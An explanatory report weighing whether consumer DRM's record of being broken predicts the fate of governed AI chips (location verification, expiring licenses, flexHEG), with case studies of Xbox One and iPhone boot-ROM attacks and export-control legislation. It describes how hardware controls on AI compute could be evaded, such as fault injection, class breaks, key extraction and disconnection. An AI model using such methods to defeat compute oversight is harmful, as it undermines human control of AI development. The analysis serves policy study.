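# Does the Record of Consumer DRM Predict the Fate of Governed AI Chips?

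## What is a governed AI chip, and why is it compared with DRM?

A governed AI chip is a data-center AI accelerator, a processor used to train and run AI models, that has a hardware-enabled mechanism. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls hardware. One such mechanism would let an outside party check which country a chip is in, and another would stop a chip from working without a valid license.

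The idea comes mainly from US export policy. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of chips powerful enough to train the largest AI models. Since then it has struggled with diversion, in which legally sold chips are moved to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may hold anywhere from a handful of chips to ten thousand.

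How much gets through is disputed. Nvidia, the dominant designer of these chips, called the diversion found so far "insignificant" in a statement that Infobae relays from MIT Technology Review. In the same month, October 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

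Critics of governed chips point to the history of consumer DRM. For decades, makers of film discs, game consoles and phones have sold devices with locks that restrict their own buyers, and buyers have broken many of those locks. The critics doubt that the locks on an AI chip would hold up any better against a foreign government.

### A lock against the owner

DRM (digital rights management) is technology that limits what the owner of a device or a copy can do with it. The term was first used for films and music, but this report also uses it for device locks such as those on game consoles.

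A game console shows how the arrangement works. The manufacturer keeps a signing key, a secret number it uses to sign software, and nobody without the key can forge the signature. Every console contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. When the customer starts a game, the firmware runs it only if its signature is valid, so the manufacturer decides what runs on a machine the customer has bought.

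Most security engineering is easier than DRM because the owner wants the lock to work, as a bank does with its vault door. With DRM, the lock must resist the person who has the device at home, a situation known as owner-as-attacker. That person can open the case, take measurements, disturb the electronics while they run, and move on to another unit after ruining one, all without anyone noticing.

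A governed AI chip would have almost the same structure. The chip maker or a regulator would keep the signing key and sign a license. The chip would check the signature and work only if the license was valid. The buyer, who might have bought the chip from a smuggler, would have it in a rack.

Many of the proposals also need keys to work in the other direction, for attestation. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, which another party can check. The manufacturer puts a private key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate that authenticates it. The statement often comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine.

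The two uses of keys fail in different ways. A license check leaves no secret in the device, so an attacker has to make the chip skip the check or return the wrong result. Attestation relies on a private key stored in the chip, and anyone who copies that key can sign false statements in the chip's name from any computer.

### What the mechanisms would do

Location verification means estimating where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers a server at a known place. A trusted party sets up this "landmark" server, say near Kuala Lumpur, and the server sends the chip a new random number each time. Otherwise, the owner could prepare the answer in advance and keep it on a computer close to the server. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip answered, and measures the round-trip time.

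Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Suppose the server near Kuala Lumpur gets a valid answer after 10 milliseconds. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It is therefore not in China, since Hainan, the closest large piece of China, is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which would lower the limit to 1,000 kilometers, but a cautious verifier would use the 1,500-kilometer limit because radio links come close to full speed.

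An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look nearer. Relaying the question to a chip hidden in another country only adds time. A slow answer alone doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because congested networks and the time the chip needs to compute a signature also slow down honest answers. The scheme can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be but can never directly show that it is somewhere else, so it depends on a rule that owners must produce a fast answer and that failing to do so is grounds for suspicion.

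This is also why the servers have to be near the data centers. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates 100 to 500 servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. IAPS researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals do not get through data-center walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares the available methods and finds that those measuring delay are the most promising.

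El Español likens the system to Apple's Find My, which people use to look for lost phones and headphones. The technology is similar, but someone who has lost a phone wants it found, and the buyer of a diverted chip does not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection, arguing that geolocation is easy to fool when the device reports its own position or the verifier infers it from the layout of the network, and that nobody has tried such methods at scale. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware would be. It still considers them an inexpensive deterrent, because a large smuggled data center would need false locations for many thousands of chips.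 That reply assumes that the smuggler must repeat the work for each chip, but one firmware flaw shared by all the chips could spare him most of it.

An operating license goes further than location verification. It is a signed permission that expires, and without a valid one the chip stops or slows down. When the chip can check the license without a live connection, the arrangement is called offline licensing. The best-known description is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They propose adding a dedicated security module to each chip and tying the chip's operation to a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. They compare this with the product licenses that unlock commercial software, so proponents as well as opponents see the likeness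 to DRM.

A third proposal would let a chip make very fast connections only within a small, fixed group of chips. The largest training runs spread their work over thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results over such connections. A restricted chip would therefore be poorly suited to a large training cluster but still useful for running finished models. A milder version, which Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists as interconnect or network verification, leaves the connections open and monitors the traffic between chips for signs of a large cluster.

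The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure, checks the work passing through against a set of rules, and can block work that breaks them. The design is called flexible because the parties to an agreement could change the rules later. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) presents it as a tool for agreements among several countries and calls for the whole design to be open source, auditable, and tamper-proof even against states. This is a specification, not an existing product. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open problem, along with the risk of leaking the owner's secrets and the variety of chips and cluster layouts that a mechanism would have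 to fit.

### Reporting and locking

These proposals differ in what a government relying on the mechanism would lose if someone broke it, and the comparison with DRM depends on that difference.

| Mechanism | What it does | Type | What the owner gains by defeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows that a chip is near a known server | Reports | A diverted chip that passes for a legal one |
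| Operating license | Stops or slows a chip without current permission | Locks | A chip that runs without permission |
| Limit on connections | Prevents fast links beyond a fixed group | Locks | A chip fit for large clusters |
| Guarantee processor | Checks work against agreed rules and can block it | Reports and locks | Forbidden work, or false proof of obedience |

DRM consists almost entirely of locks. A pirate gets what he wants as soon as he unlocks a console, and the manufacturer permanently loses control of that console unless it can find a way to lock it again. License checks on AI chips and limits on their connections are also locks, so breaking them would have the same result.

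A mechanism that only reports does not restrict what a chip can do. A smuggled chip with location verification computes at full speed whether or not its reports are believable, and its new owner can stop the reports by disconnecting it from the public network, without attacking the chip. The government would lose information, but it can also learn from shipping records, inspections, and the absence of an expected answer. As IAPS describes it, regulators would use location data to decide where to send investigators, while shutting down or throttling a chip remotely would require other mechanisms. The record of broken DRM is therefore weaker evidence against reporting than against locking. It is still relevant because a believable report depends on a private key inside a chip the owner possesses, and DRM has had great trouble protecting secrets stored that way.

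Geofencing both verifies a chip's location and limits what the chip does outside a set boundary. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists it beside satellite positioning and timed signals.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The main bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, concerns reporting and would not disable chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the sponsors of the House version include Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would have the Commerce Department set up location verification for advanced AI chips, require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion,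 and order a study of further safeguards. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism."

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily produce governed chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic on-site audits, periodic certification by a company headquartered in the US, and timed signals to a landmark server as alternative ways to comply, and left room for others. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reads the version that the committee passed in the same way, with the Commerce Department choosing the mechanism and any one being enough. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal training, points out that the text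 calls for "periodic" inspections, when they would need to be random because an owner who knows the date can move the chips. The committee's version also gives the department a year, up from the 2025 bill's deadline of 180 days after enactment.

Industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and in March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster disputes that they are infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, so it rests on the word of one interested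 party. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute gave it some support, telling Transformer that, by Nvidia's own documentation, the processors already contain the key that location tracking needs. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that signal-based checks would be the cheapest of the options in the bill.

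Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House approved its version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026, while the Senate had stalled on a procedural vote, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers have to agree on a single text. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It was still undecided that day whether the final text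 would include them. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip bills would pass at as much as 65%. That guess covers the bills as a group, not the Chip Security Act specifically.

Infobae reports that Foster will go further next year by proposing licenses for operating advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its license before going online. That would be a lock in the full DRM sense, and this would be the first of these bills to which the DRM history that critics cite applies directly.

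Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own. On November 30, 2026, it said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, when Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) described it as a service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of chips. Its new purpose is to establish which chips a provider has and where they are when the Commerce Department audits that provider. Nvidia says in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips so far. The company will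 also check customers' sites after delivery.

A provider installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads operating data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool supports attestation on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and works without it on the older Hopper generation. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the data include network delay, and each chip signs the whole package using a certificate it receives during manufacture. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location or when the requirement takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for providers that fail to comply.

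Fleet Intelligence depends on customers installing it, which a smuggler will not do. It can therefore show that a chip has gone missing from an approved site, but not where the chip went. Like the Chip Security Act, it contains no lock. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips have no "kill switches" and that it thinks such switches are a bad idea. Transformer reports that the company is worried in part that foreign customers will not trust chips that another government can monitor.

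### The opening exchange

The argument over locks began before the bills. CNAS published its report in January 2024, and Chris Rohlf, a computer-security researcher, responded to it that April. Much of the later debate repeats one or the other.

Aarne, Fist and Withers point out that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the features that governance would need. The iPhone blocks apps that Apple has not authorized. Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games rely on a security component in the player's computer to catch cheats. Google owns the chips it checks and wants the check to succeed, so its example is weak evidence about a hostile owner. The phone and the game are closer to the case of a smuggled accelerator, because the device's owner may want to defeat the control.

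The CNAS report acknowledges that commercial versions of these features are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimates that leading firms could build adequate protection in 18 months to four years, and it recommends that governments not wait for the finished product. Chips already bound for risky destinations could get an early form of license through a firmware update. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone opened a device and may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Tamper-resistant hardware, which prevents an intruder from successfully opening a device, would come last. The report holds that the protection needed depends on the setting, from customers with little wish to cheat to openly hostile ones.

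Rohlf (2024) treats the CNAS report together with a similar one from RAND, a policy research institute. He calls the idea "conceptually very similar" to DRM "in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation." He argues that a state that can buy many chips can usually manage the physical attacks that all hardware is open to. It will also extract the firmware, search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. One flaw in shared software would then let it compromise every chip with almost no further work per chip, which security engineers call a class break. Rohlf thinks a mechanism is worth having only if the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip.

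He also doubts that repairs will work as they do for ordinary software, because the adversary holds the chips that need them. CNAS's answer is a security module that would keep a chip with outdated firmware from running, so the owner would have to install the repair. This works as long as the flaw is not in the module itself, since an attacker who has defeated the module's update check can skip the update.

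Rohlf agrees that the CNAS report has a good example of a consumer lock that has lasted, the Secure Enclave. This separate processor guards the keys in an iPhone and has "largely held up" in recent years. But he argues that much more is at stake in an unlocked export control than in an unlocked phone, so attackers will spend far more on breaking a chip's lock than phone hackers ever have. He gives no figures for phones or chips. He concludes that a mechanism has to be "near perfect" to be of lasting value, a much higher standard than the CNAS report sets for the early stages it describes.

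## Is it true that DRM always gets broken, and what would that prove?

Rohlf's objection, like most versions of the skeptics' case, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consumer locks fall sooner or later.
2. A governed AI chip is a lock of the same kind.
3. Its attackers will be stronger than the people who attack consumer devices.
4. Therefore the locks on governed AI chips will fall too.

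The skeptics' argument requires locks to fail seriously enough and early enough to matter. Hackers can open a device in a way that does its maker almost no harm, and a lock that fails after the device has become obsolete has still done most of its job.

### The record of two strong locks

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and more than twelve years passed before anyone publicly broke the code at the base of its security. Hackers had jailbroken its main rival, the PlayStation 4, by 2016, removing Sony's limits on what software it would run, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. In March 2026 Pure Xbox (2026) and other outlets reported that Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, had broken the Xbox One with an attack named Bliss.

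Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM, the first code that the console's security processor runs. The factory writes this code permanently into the chip. It checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, so whoever controls the boot ROM controls everything that starts later. Microsoft had kept the boot ROM to about 19 kilobytes and added random delays so that an attacker could not easily tell when a given step would happen. The abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes the layers above the boot ROM as disposable, because a hacker who broke one version of the system software still couldn't decrypt or run the next.

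He used fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's electrical supply so that it makes a mistake. He needed two mistakes during a single start, and each came about 1 percent of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one success in 10,000 starts

He reached that rate only after finding the right settings, which took custom equipment and millions of restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes the result as "a complete compromise of the console", in which the attacker can run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft can't repair the flaw, because no update can change code that is part of the chip. However, the attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires soldering parts to the circuit board.

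Microsoft had prepared for this general kind of attack. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, report that the console's designers treated every exposed pin as a possible point of attack. They did not worry about tampering inside the chip, reasoning that it would cost an attacker more than several games. Harrison and colleagues count fault injection as an attack from outside, because it manipulates the chip's inputs without altering the silicon. So Bliss succeeded through the kind of attack that Microsoft had chosen to defend against. Careful engineering delayed the break by twelve years but did not prevent it.

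The console's record before 2026 wasn't quite clean either. In 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released an attack that gave users control of the part of the system where apps run. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* quotes one of them as saying that it "isn't a jailbreak", because owners get the same access by switching on Microsoft's official developer mode. The attack did not allow piracy. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

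The Secure Enclave, which Rohlf says CNAS cited as a counterexample, has a more complicated record. CNAS (2024) still called it "highly reliable" in December 2024. Distinguishing between two locks in the iPhone helps in judging that claim. One controls what software the main processor may run, and the other, the enclave, guards the keys to the user's data.

The lock on the main processor has failed twice since 2019 in ways that Apple cannot repair on phones it has already sold. Researchers published the first of these boot ROM flaws, checkm8, in 2019. In June 2026, the research firm Paradigm Shift published an attack using the second, which affects phones with the A12 and A13 chips that Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones* reports that the attacker must connect to the phone by USB. Paradigm Shift told Apple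 about the flaw before publishing, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).

Neither flaw opened the enclave by itself. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, noted that an attacker using checkm8 still could not reach the data the enclave protects without the phone's PIN or fingerprint. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) that Apple's engineers designed the enclave assuming that someone would find another boot ROM flaw. According to 9to5Mac, Paradigm Shift says its attack also leaves the enclave intact, although the attack "opens up wider attack vectors" against it.

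The enclave has had failures of its own, though. In 2017 a hacker published what he claimed was the key for decrypting its firmware, according to MacRumors (2017). Such a key lets researchers read the firmware and look for flaws, but it doesn't unlock anyone's phone. A more serious failure was blackbird, a flaw in the enclave's boot code. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* lists the A8, A9 and A10 iPhone chips and Apple's T2 security chip as affected, and says the flaw works only together with another boot attack. Researchers at Iron Peak combined it with checkm8 to attack the T2, which protects some Macs, and Apple cannot patch that combination either, according to ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability*.

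Rohlf's phrase "largely held up" is therefore accurate for the enclave in newer phones but too generous for older ones. For governed chips, the iPhone is a better precedent for attestation than for license checks. Attestation resembles the enclave because it depends on guarding a secret, while a license check resembles the lock that failed because it decides whether the main processor may run. CNAS would put the license check in a dedicated security module, which might be as strong as the enclave, but the module would still have to be able to stop the main processor, and an attacker could target that connection.

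### What the record leaves out

Hackers make headlines when they break a console's DRM but not when they try to break a device and give up, and nobody keeps a list of the DRM systems that were never broken. A list of famous cases will therefore always make DRM look weak.

Harrison and colleagues offer another reason to discount the famous cases. They reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that sound design and careful implementation would prevent most of them. The modchips that people soldered into older game consoles, for example, exploited errors in the makers' security. A chip designer who learns from those errors could avoid similar attacks. But the survey covers attacks, not a sample of devices, and it is much easier to call a flaw preventable after someone has exploited it. Gaasedelen also broke into a later Microsoft console even though the company had learned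 from its earlier ones.

A DRM system's long survival can also make it look stronger than it is. According to Kotaku, the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer suggests that few people had a reason to attack the Xbox One. Since 2016, its owners have been able to install their own apps and emulators through the official developer mode, which is what most people want from a jailbreak. The PlayStation 4 also outsold it two to one. The Xbox One may therefore have lasted twelve years partly because few people tried to break it.

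Secret breaks don't appear in the record. Trail of Bits wrote in 2019 that it would not be surprising if Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-searching tools to police forces, had already used the flaw behind checkm8. The first break may therefore have happened before any researcher published an attack. A government that had broken into diverted AI chips would have strong reason to keep it secret.

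These errors bias the record in different directions, and no one has the data to correct for them. The evidence doesn't show that consumer locks *always* get broken. It does fit the weaker claim that someone will eventually break the lock on a popular device, given time and interest. That claim is enough for the skeptics if the break comes early and if unlocking one device does real damage.

### Four meanings of "broken"

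People call a lock "broken" when someone opens a single device once, when someone publishes the method, when the method becomes cheap enough for many people to use, or when the lock fails at its purpose and its maker loses whatever it was protecting. A lock can be broken in some of these senses and not others.

| Case | One device opened | Method published | Cheap use by many | Purpose defeated |
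|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One apps, 2024 | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes, until the patch | No |
| Xbox One boot ROM, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Barely, because the console is old |
| iPhone boot ROM, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Possible, since the code is public | No, for the user's data |
| A film that leaks | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

TechSpot describes Bliss as the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defenses. Skeptics are right that this method broke the console's protection, but by then Microsoft had already had more than twelve years to sell games for the console.

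Films and music are the worst case for DRM, because one person who extracts an unprotected copy can put it online, where anyone can copy it for free. People who download it never encounter the DRM, so it doesn't matter to them that millions of other discs remain secure. DRM fails at its purpose as soon as one device is cracked, even if the method stays secret and nobody else could repeat it.

Games are an intermediate case. Gaasedelen's attack makes it possible to decrypt Xbox One games, but a decrypted game still needs a machine that will run it.

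Computing capacity can't be copied. Someone who unlocks one AI accelerator gets the work of one accelerator. Suppose training a large model takes 10,000 chips for 90 days. A single chip would need 900,000 days, or almost 2,500 years, to do the same work, even if it could hold the model. To defeat an export control, a buyer has to unlock thousands of chips, so the third sense of "broken" matters far more for AI chips than for films.

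That advantage has limits, because some things connected with the chip can be copied. An attack method can spread, which is why a class break is so damaging, and so can a private key extracted from one chip. A trained model is also a file, so an organization with enough opened chips for one training run can share the model with others that have none.

The policy can also fail even if no lock is broken. Rohlf points out that unless every chip covered by the export rules carries the mechanism, "an adversary will just choose the shortest path to the compute they require." That path may be older chips without locks, or chips that the adversary makes itself. An unbroken lock would then prove as little about whether the policy works as a single break does.

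### Are governed chips the same kind of lock?

The earliest governed AI chips would be protected much like game consoles. CNAS's suggested first step, a license delivered by firmware update, would rely on security features that manufacturers built for ordinary commercial use. The record of consoles is a reasonable guide to how that arrangement would fare.

Later designs could avoid the Xbox One's weakness. Its many layers all depended on one small program, so Gaasedelen needed to defeat only that. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that firmware-based mechanisms could also be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would independently check that the chip has current authorization, so an attacker who disabled one would gain very little.

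No console has had anything like this, so console history can't show whether the idea works. The paper presents a design for future chips. Thousands of copies of one block would share any mistake in its design, and they would all have to accept permissions from the same issuer, so a stolen signing key would work on every one of them. Still, the Xbox One is built differently, so its fate is weaker evidence about such a chip than about one that relies on a license in firmware.

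The difference in attackers, which Rohlf stresses, helps the skeptics, as the Xbox One shows. Microsoft could ignore attacks on the inside of the chip because no player would pay for one. Harrison and colleagues explain that these attacks need more expensive and less accessible tools than attacks on a circuit board, where the features an attacker has to manipulate are between a hundred and a million times larger. They add that attacks inside the chip become a realistic threat when the adversary is a state. The designer of a governed chip therefore has to plan for them, and the Xbox One's twelve years are no evidence of how long a lock would last against them.

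### What a temporary lock is worth

If consumer history shows that locks tend to fail eventually, then how long they last matters most. An AI chip loses value as faster ones appear, so its lock needs to hold only while the chip is worth having.

Assume that a chip is competitive for four years and that its lock holds for three. The lock then denies the unauthorized owner three of the four useful years, or 75 percent. In general:

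share of useful life denied = years the lock holds ÷ years the chip is competitive

The share can't exceed 100 percent, because a lock that outlasts the chip's competitive life denies nothing more. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Chip is competitive for | Lock holds 1 year | Lock holds 3 years | Lock holds 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 years | 25% | 75% | 100% |
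| 6 years | 17% | 50% | 83% |

Rapid progress in chips helps the defender, because even a mediocre lock is useful if a chip stays competitive for only two years. The same lock is much less useful if progress is slow or the buyer can't get anything better. A Chinese company that can't buy the newest accelerators may be glad to run six-year-old ones.

The PlayStation 4 came out in November 2013 and hackers had jailbroken it by 2016, so its lock held for roughly two to three years. On a chip with a four-year life, a lock that held that long would deny an attacker 50 to 75 percent of the chip's life. The Xbox One's lock lasted about three times as long as such a chip would. Both figures probably overstate how long a governed chip's lock would hold, because they rely on the dates of publicly known breaks and the attackers were not states.

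Treating all years alike understates the value of delay, because a chip is worth most when it is new. If its value falls in a straight line to zero over four years, which is again an assumption, the first year accounts for almost 44 percent of the total value and the first three years for about 94 percent.

Measuring a lock's protection from the date a design goes on sale overstates it, because many of the chips reach buyers later. Suppose a design stays competitive for four years and a flaw shared by all its chips lets someone break the lock after three. The lock has lasted for 75 percent of the design's competitive life, but someone who buys the chip two years after launch loses only one of the two useful years left, or 50 percent. A patient buyer can also collect locked chips cheaply and wait for someone to break the lock. If the break is secret, the seller will keep shipping chips, believing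 that the lock still works.

### When the lock replaces the ban

So far the comparison has been between a chip with a lock and the same chip without one. Critics instead compare exporting locked chips with banning exports. If a government allows exports because it trusts the lock, and the lock fails, its rival ends up with chips that a ban would have blocked.

To reward chip companies for building in security features, CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department consider relaxing its "presumption of denial", the policy of normally refusing export applications, for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS would also let the department grant licenses by region according to how secure a chip is. It wants testers to attack the security features before anyone relies on them in hostile settings. US companies would earn money that they lose under a ban, but the risk is that China gets more chips before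 the features have been shown to work.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that under a ban smugglers deliver 100,000 unlocked chips, each useful for four years. The rival gets 400,000 chip-years, a chip-year being one chip working for one year. Now suppose the government lifts the ban and sells a million locked chips, and the lock falls for all of them after three years. The rival gets one unrestricted year from each:

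1,000,000 chips × 1 year = 1,000,000 chip-years

The lock denies the rival 75 percent of each chip's useful life, which is a good result by the earlier measure, but the rival still has two and a half times as much unrestricted computing as under the ban. If the government had kept the ban and the smuggled chips had carried the same lock, the rival would have had 100,000 chip-years.

The outcome also depends on how many chips the attackers can open. If they can open only one in five of the million chips, they get 200,000 chip-years, half of what smuggling brought them. The effect of the ban is uncertain too, because smuggling could grow while it is in force. A government that discovers the break can stop further sales, but it can't recall the chips already exported.

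This objection applies less to reporting mechanisms. The Chip Security Act would add location verification to the existing export rules, so if owners learned to defeat it, the government would be in roughly the same position as today. It could be somewhat worse off if false reports led inspectors to skip sites they would otherwise have visited.

The same arithmetic explains why Rohlf and CNAS set such different standards from similar evidence. If sales of locked chips replace the ban, and ten are sold for every one that smugglers would have delivered, the lock has to deny 90 percent of the chips' useful life just to match the ban. That means holding for more than three and a half years out of four. If fifty are sold for every smuggled one, the figure is 98 percent. Rohlf's demand for a "near perfect" mechanism is about right for that policy. If the ban stays and the lock is added to it, a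 lock that lasts only one year still takes away a quarter of the use that smugglers' customers would have had, though that doesn't count the cost of building the lock or the buyers it scares off.

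## Do licenses that expire avoid the weakness of a one-time unlock?

Many consumer locks check permission only once. A program accepts a product key and never checks again, so a stolen or forged key can work for the life of the computer. The owner of a chip with an operating license has to keep renewing the license. This protects well against stolen permission, but much less against an attacker who breaks the part of the chip that checks permission. The attacks on the Xbox One and the iPhone were of this second kind.

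### How a chip gets permission to run

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has a detailed design for such a license. Each of the chip's many small security blocks goes through the same steps on its own:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use. It is 128 bits long and comes from a small circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits.
2. The chip sends the nonce to the authorizer, the regulator or other body that decides who may use the chip. The message normally passes through the chip's owner.
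3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a license for that nonce and sends the license back.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, a count of the operations it will still permit.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the piece of ordinary logic that it controls, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

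The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so cutting the power can only reduce it. If a block kept its allowance through a power cut, it would need memory that holds data without electricity, and an owner could try to restore an older, larger number in that memory.

Engineers call a control like an expiring license a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. A kill switch instead waits for an "off" signal, which a smuggler can block by unplugging the network cable or shielding the room. Petrie reasons that nobody can reliably send such a signal to a chip in an unknown place. In his design the chip is off by default, so shielding it only blocks the licenses it needs. An owner can escape location verification by disconnecting the chip, but not a license requirement, because the chip eventually stops without new licenses.

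### What a stolen license is worth

A license is valid for only one nonce from one block. If a thief copies it to another chip, the check fails because that chip has a different nonce. Reusing it on the same chip also fails because the block has already switched to a new nonce. A thief can therefore gain at most the allowance from one license.

Reuse would work if a block ever generated a nonce that the authorizer had already signed. A footnote in Petrie's paper estimates how many signed licenses would exist after five years. Its factors multiply to:

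1,000 blocks × 1 million chips × 2 licenses a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 trillion licenses

The footnote gives 36 trillion, which is ten times too high. (That total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number the paper uses when it estimates how much space the blocks take up.) A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license is therefore:

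(3.65 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶

The paper puts the chance that a new nonce will match at 10⁻²⁵, which makes the design look ten times weaker than the paper's assumptions imply. The conclusion holds either way. At the corrected figure of 10⁻²⁶, someone who could draw a trillion new nonces would still have only about one chance in 100 trillion of a match.

This depends on the numbers being random. If an attacker could make the random-number circuit produce only a million different values, nonces would soon repeat and old licenses would work again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. He would also build some blocks that use a counter instead. The nonce would then be the block's identity number plus the number of licenses it has used. The block would record each license by permanently altering a tiny element called an antifuse, and daily licenses for five years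 would use up about 2,000 of them.

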